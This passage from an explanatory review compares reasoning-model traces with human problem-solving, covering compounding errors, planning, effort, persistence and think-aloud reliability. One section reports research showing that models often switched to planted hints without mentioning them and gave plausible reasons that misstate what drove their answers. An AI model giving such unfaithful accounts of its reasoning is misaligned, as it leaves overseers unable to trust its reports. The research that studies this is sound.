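As in the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each right with probability 0.99, and any wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

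0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the agent catches and repairs four in five errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of success becomes

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

This assumes that checking never makes a correct step wrong. If it does so for one correct step in a thousand, the figure falls to about 74%.

A plan can help by avoiding unnecessary steps. If it shortens a task from 100 steps to 80, the chance of success without any repairs rises from 37% to 45%. But a plan can also rest on a false assumption that ruins the task. If this happens with one plan in ten, the chance of success falls to 40%, and if it happens with one in five, to 36%, slightly worse than with no plan. An agent that can replan may recover in some of these cases.

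Real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the purpose of a function in step 3 may write 20 later steps that fit together perfectly and are all wrong. Cai and colleagues describe this with a simplified equation,

eₜ₊₁ = J eₜ + εₜ,

where eₜ is the distance from a correct solution after step t, J is the factor by which the next step shrinks or enlarges it, and εₜ is any new error. If J is 0.5, an early error almost disappears within ten steps. If J is 1.2, it grows to about six times its original size. They offer this as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a measurement. It suggests that catching an error early is worth more than catching it late, which the calculation with four in five errors ignores.

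Dependence between steps can also make the simple estimate too pessimistic. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the others. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of the tasks because the errors are concentrated in the harder half. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will finish a long task.

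### When planning first is worth it

A written plan is most likely to help when a task has several connected parts and the model tends to skip some of them. The model should look at the files or other material before planning, and it should be able to revise the plan. Reminders are useful in long runs. For a small change that is easy to undo, planning may take more time than it saves, and developers interviewed by Felder and colleagues often skipped it for such work.

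There is little evidence from everyday use. Open-source developers increasingly store plan files for agents alongside their code, but *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of these files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes checking whether changes with a plan file are accepted faster and reversed less often than similar changes without one. Outside programming, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of spreadsheet agents, describes earlier findings on planning with people as mixed, because plans can make a task clearer but also give users more to think about.

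Most experiments that varied the plan used small or older models on tasks that needed a single repair. The strongest models of late 2026 already organise such work well, so a written plan may add little to it. They now also work on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, where a wrong early decision can affect hours of work. Controlled comparisons with and without a plan have not yet covered tasks that long.

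## How far does the comparison with human problem-solving hold?

Teachers tell pupils to plan first, write down partial results and check the answer. Reasoning models do all of this in writing too. But they learned from text written by people, so their traces might look human even if they worked in a completely different way. A closer comparison has to consider what the writing is for, how effort varies between problems, and how accurately the words reflect the thinking.

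### What scratch work does for people

Someone multiplying 47 by 36 without paper might work out 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add the two. Each step is easy, but it is hard to remember 1,410 while working out 282. People keep such numbers in working memory, which holds only about four items at a time. Graham Hitch ran experiments on mental arithmetic in the 1970s and attributed many errors to people forgetting the original numbers or a partial result before using them.

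Writing down 1,410 solves this problem. In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading as using a physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Writing down a number is one example, and counting on one's fingers is another. Paper also lets people inspect their work. Someone who sketches a geometry problem may then see two equal angles that they hadn't noticed while drawing.

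*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likened a model's written steps to a notebook that spares a person's short-term memory. The study used trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Writing out the steps helped ChatGPT models avoid such answers, but they solved most of the questions even when the researchers required the shortest possible answer.

The notebook comparison is only partly right. A written result is useful to a model, as it is to a person, because the next step can start from it. But a model needs to write because a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token, not because it would otherwise forget the result, since the question and the trace both stay in its context. A model can still use that context badly. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes miscounted two pieces of fruit when the prompt also contained irrelevant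 statistics.

Other uses of paper carry over less well. A person can turn a problem into a diagram and see something new in it, while a written trace gives a model back the same tokens it produced. A person can also throw away a failed attempt and start on a clean sheet, but a model's failed attempt normally stays in its input and can influence the next one. A person can think for ten minutes without writing anything, whereas an ordinary model has to process more tokens to do any further work on a problem.

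### Knowing when to change course

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya divided problem-solving into four stages: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out, and looking back at the result. R1's traces follow a roughly similar order, from restating the problem to reconsidering a provisional answer. But people can go through all four stages and still do badly if they don't notice that an approach is failing.

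Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, recorded students and mathematicians solving problems. In about 60% of more than 100 recordings, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it until time ran out. One pair spent their 20 minutes trying to calculate an area, and afterwards could not say how the area would have helped. A mathematician who tried a geometry problem began with fewer of the relevant facts in mind than most of the students. He spent more than half his time trying to understand the problem, and solved it after dropping many ideas that led nowhere.

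Schoenfeld then taught a course in which he regularly interrupted students to ask what they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end, fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the earlier pattern. Students could therefore learn control, in the psychologists' sense, separately from the mathematics.

Skilled people are also good at choosing when to think longer. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They found that players spent more time on positions where further thought was more useful, and that better players did this more strongly. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied did nearly the opposite, rechecking easy problems more than hard ones. When Yang and colleagues started reasoning models on the wrong subject, the models often stayed on it, much like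 Schoenfeld's students.

### Response times and trace lengths

In November 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT published a study in PNAS comparing the effort people and reasoning models need to solve the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven kinds of problems, measuring people's response times and counting the tokens in the models' traces. Arithmetic required the least effort from both groups. ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that changes one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid, required the most. The preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had already found this match in four domains.

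Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven task averages, and many measures of work would separate simple sums from ARC puzzles. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response time.

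Critics replied in the same journal. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that GPT-OSS-120B writes long traces even for 2 + 2, and suggested that models have learned to be wordy. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were describing how much work problems demand, and that a trace's length can predict human effort even if the trace is not faithful.

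Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of task. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every level. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with effort. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns during training how much to write on each problem.

However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic it had almost no effect. If trace lengths stay about the same, their correlation with human response times must too. Hu and Wang note that the result would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the data are about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference as if it does. By convention, even moderate evidence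 requires a ratio of three.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. Harder sums, such as those with a carry or a third number, took people longer than easier ones, and the models' traces were also longer in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying significantly slowed people when sums were written in digits but not in words. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced this difference better than the smaller model. A general habit of writing too much would not explain such a specific match.

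The match depends on training. In another study that Hu and Wang describe, the average correlation was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning but 0.34 for models fine-tuned to imitate those models' traces. The fine-tuned models learned to write long traces but learned less well which problems need them. This fits the earlier maze results, where trace length tracked difficulty only on familiar mazes.

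### Giving up and carrying on

Two students can agree on which problems are hard and still respond differently, if one soon gives up and the other fills pages without getting anywhere. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, mostly using the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The study included six open reasoning models. Converted to percentages, its estimates show how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed ones:

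| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements about physical and social situations | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the first two tasks, people who succeeded tended to spend longer, while models tended to write more when they failed. But on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, however, and the result for models reversed when Wang analysed models and people together on the same problems.

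Wang explains the difference by the value of another step. Let V be the expected value of giving the best answer currently available, and κ the cost of one more step. It is worth continuing if

E[V(after the step) − V(now)] > κ.

For a person, κ includes time and boredom. A model trained only to answer correctly isn't penalized for using 10,000 extra tokens, so even a tiny chance of improvement justifies them. Records of people's edits to the ARC grids support part of this explanation. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still failed. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the link between time and success.

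Other explanations are possible. The human data don't identify participants, so conscientious people may have taken longer and succeeded more often. Each model tried each problem once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same one.

The human pattern also depends on whether people can give up on a problem. In Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues' *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), people combined four numbers to make 24, and each problem ended only when they solved it or three minutes had passed. They tried more operations on the problems they failed, as one would expect, since they could finish early only by solving the problem.

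### What people say and what models write

The content of human and model reasoning can also be compared directly. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which they revised in November 2026, did this as follows:

1. They wrote 30 problems that required no specialist knowledge. Ten were word problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases involving several points of view.
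2. They recruited 240 people online, who solved between one and 13 problems each while thinking aloud. Software transcribed the recordings, and 1,346 transcripts were usable.
3. They collected one trace for each problem from each of 15 open models, 450 in all.
4. GPT-4.1 looked for 28 features in every transcript and trace, such as verifying a step or managing goals. It scored each feature 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present.

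Longer texts contain more of everything, so the researchers adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(number of words),

where 368 is the median length. A score of 2 in a trace of 1,000 words becomes 1.71.

Every feature that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. The two that were more common in people were awareness of the situation, by 22%, and awareness of their own knowledge and abilities, by 7.5%. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant explained that slow replies hurt because "timely texting is important to me", whereas Olmo-3-7B analysed the situation step by step as an outside observer.

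The two groups also differed in what happened when they got the answer wrong:

| Average adjusted score | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | about 1.8 |
| Verifying steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluating overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People who failed were usually much less coherent, and some said they were bad at this type of problem, but the models' wrong traces were almost as coherent as their right ones. A reader who is used to judging people by how clearly they reason would therefore miss many of a model's errors. A lack of verification was a better sign of error in the models' traces than in people's speech.

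Part of that difference may come from the mix of problems. The verification score was 0.76 lower on the open-ended cases than on the word problems for models, and 0.16 lower for people. If the models made most of their errors on the open-ended cases, their wrong traces would contain little verification for that reason alone. Models also managed their goals less on these cases, while people did so slightly more. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves on problems with definite answers and do it less when there is nothing to recalculate.

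In a larger set of traces, models most often started on a solution immediately, but the most successful approach began by picking out the relevant facts. Pólya put this stage first, and Schoenfeld's mathematician spent most of his time on it. When the researchers gave models instructions based on the successful order, the five strongest gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem. The instructions also contained a lot of practical advice, so the order may not explain the whole gain.

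The exact scores may be inaccurate because GPT-4.1 did the marking. Li and colleagues refined its instructions using pilot transcripts that two people had scored, but automatic marking can still go wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues had seven language models turn transcripts into diagrams of each person's search, and every model agreed with the two human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. If GPT-4.1 recognises a feature more easily in models' tidy writing than in people's hesitant speech, models will score higher even when both reason in the same way.

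GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, and 62% of the human attempts counted as wrong. For problems without a definite answer, it compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sound answer given in rambling speech could easily lose that comparison, which would make incoherence look more closely linked to failure than it is.

People don't say every step of their reasoning aloud. Someone who adds 7 and 5 without effort rarely mentions it, so the lower human scores on most features don't show that people reason less. The two features that were more common in speech are more convincing evidence of a real difference, because leaving steps unsaid would lower the human scores, not raise them.

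Even when a model is asked to imitate a struggling student, it tends to be too coherent. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, gave GPT-4.1 remarks that chemistry students had made while solving problems and asked it to continue in their place. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began setting out a complete solution. It also overestimated the students' chance of getting the next step right, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 when given more information about the problem. The researchers attribute this partly to training on experts' solutions and partly to the absence of the memory limits that break up human speech. Because GPT-4.1 was imitating students, the results don't show how a reasoning model's own trace relates to its answer.

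### How reliable are people's reports?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can report how they think. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such reports are good evidence if people speak while they work and say what is going through their minds without trying to explain it. Someone adding 29 and 57 can say "six, carry one" because the words are already in her working memory. If an experimenter asks why she started with the units, she has to work out a reason, which may be wrong and may change what she does next. Even under good conditions, people don't report steps that have become automatic.

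Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud changes how people think. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the number game and another 60 just to play. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that was not quite significant. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer. But the same problems were hard for both groups, so speaking seems to have slowed people down without changing how they searched. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 94 studies, which found no sign that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

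Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had been more pessimistic in 1977 about people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter gave a hint by brushing against one cord so that it swung. Many soon solved the problem by swinging a cord, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

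A reasoning trace, like a think-aloud record, comes before the answer, but models rely on it more than people rely on thinking aloud. Thinking silently made little difference to people in the number game, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved only half as many competition problems without written reasoning. When a model can't solve a problem any other way, its trace is more like scratch paper, and the model often uses the partial results it wrote there.

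A trace is closer to the explanations Nisbett and Wilson described when it is read as an account of why a model favours an answer. The planted-hint experiments almost repeat the one with the cords, since models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Gemini 2.5 Flash's arguments about the Argentine salt flat resemble the shoppers' explanations, because they gave plausible reasons for an answer that seems to have come partly from a general tendency to answer "no". A single trace can therefore contain a calculation the model really used and also give a false impression of why it chose that method. When a model explains its answer afterwards, the explanation meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions even less well.

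According to MIT News, de Varda and Fedorenko also doubt that models think in the words of their traces. They suggest that the real computation is abstract and non-verbal, as they believe human thought is.

Psychologists can check a verbal report against an independent record of what the person did. Li and colleagues propose a similar check for models, in which researchers change the outcome of one kind of step, such as a verification, and see whether the answer changes to match. This could show that some parts of a trace are reliable reports and others are not.

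### When thinking makes things worse

Careful thought sometimes makes people do worse. For example, describing a stranger's face in words can make it harder to recognise later. The first experiments on this, published in 1990, found a large effect. A 2014 replication across many laboratories confirmed the effect, but recognition dropped by only 4 or 16 percentage points, depending on the timing.

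In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning impairs models' performance on six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation impairs people's.

| Task | Why deliberation may harm people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letters follow a hidden grammar | They look for simple rules and lose their feel for the pattern | Harm |
| Recognising a face | Words capture little of what a face looks like | Harm |
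| Learning labels that have exceptions | They look for a general rule and overlook the exceptions | Harm |
| Noticing that two statements conflict | Explaining how both could be true makes them seem compatible | No consistent harm |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills | Imagining the movement works better than reasoning | No consistent harm |
| Choosing between flats with many features | They can't keep all the features in mind | No consistent harm |

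The largest drop was on the hidden grammar, where o1-preview scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did without written reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. On the task with exceptions, GPT-4o needed about four times as many passes through the examples when it reasoned step by step.

Verbal reasoning harmed models mainly on tasks that verbal rules fit badly, a problem that people and models share. The harm was less consistent on tasks where it depends on something specific to people, such as limited memory or a sense of movement. A model choosing between flats, for example, has all their features in its input and can go through them one by one. The finding in people is also doubtful for this task, because a large replication in 2015 found no benefit from choosing without deliberation.

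Later studies have found that reasoning can also hurt performance on other kinds of task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off when given one example. Gemma4-31B's reasoning mode made almost no difference on four tasks that the model could already do nearly perfectly. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that reasoning helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

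*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer about problems that require inferring what other people know or believe. Limiting the number of tokens reduced these failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning partly caused them and was not just a sign of harder problems. Models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for reasons to justify one. They were less likely to choose a wrong option when they had to reach their own conclusion first.

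These results give only limited support to the comparison with human problem-solving. Checking a word letter by letter should help a person recognise a palindrome, so a model that gets worse at this task when it reasons is failing in a way that people probably wouldn't.

### The comparison point by point

Most of the direct comparisons used models with public traces, and few of those were among the strongest of their time.

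| Question | Where the comparison stands |
|---|---|
| Does writing make partial results available for later steps? | Holds, though people write to avoid forgetting and models to gain further computation |
| Do the same kinds of problem take more effort? | Holds across broad types of task, more loosely for individual problems |
| Do people and models continue for longer in the same circumstances? | Fails on ARC puzzles and probably on intuitive judgements; unclear on relational reasoning |
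| Does incoherent reasoning signal a wrong answer? | Holds for people, mostly fails for models |
| Do both keep monitoring their work when there is no definite answer? | Fails for the models tested, which did so much less |
| Can both leave out what influenced an answer? | Holds |
| Does deliberation harm both on the same tasks? | Holds on three of the six tasks from 2024 |
| Does giving the same model a larger, randomly assigned budget make its long failed attempts worthwhile? | Untested in these comparisons; Wang proposes the experiment |
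| Do the strongest models of late 2026 resemble people more closely? | Untested by outsiders where developers hide the raw traces |
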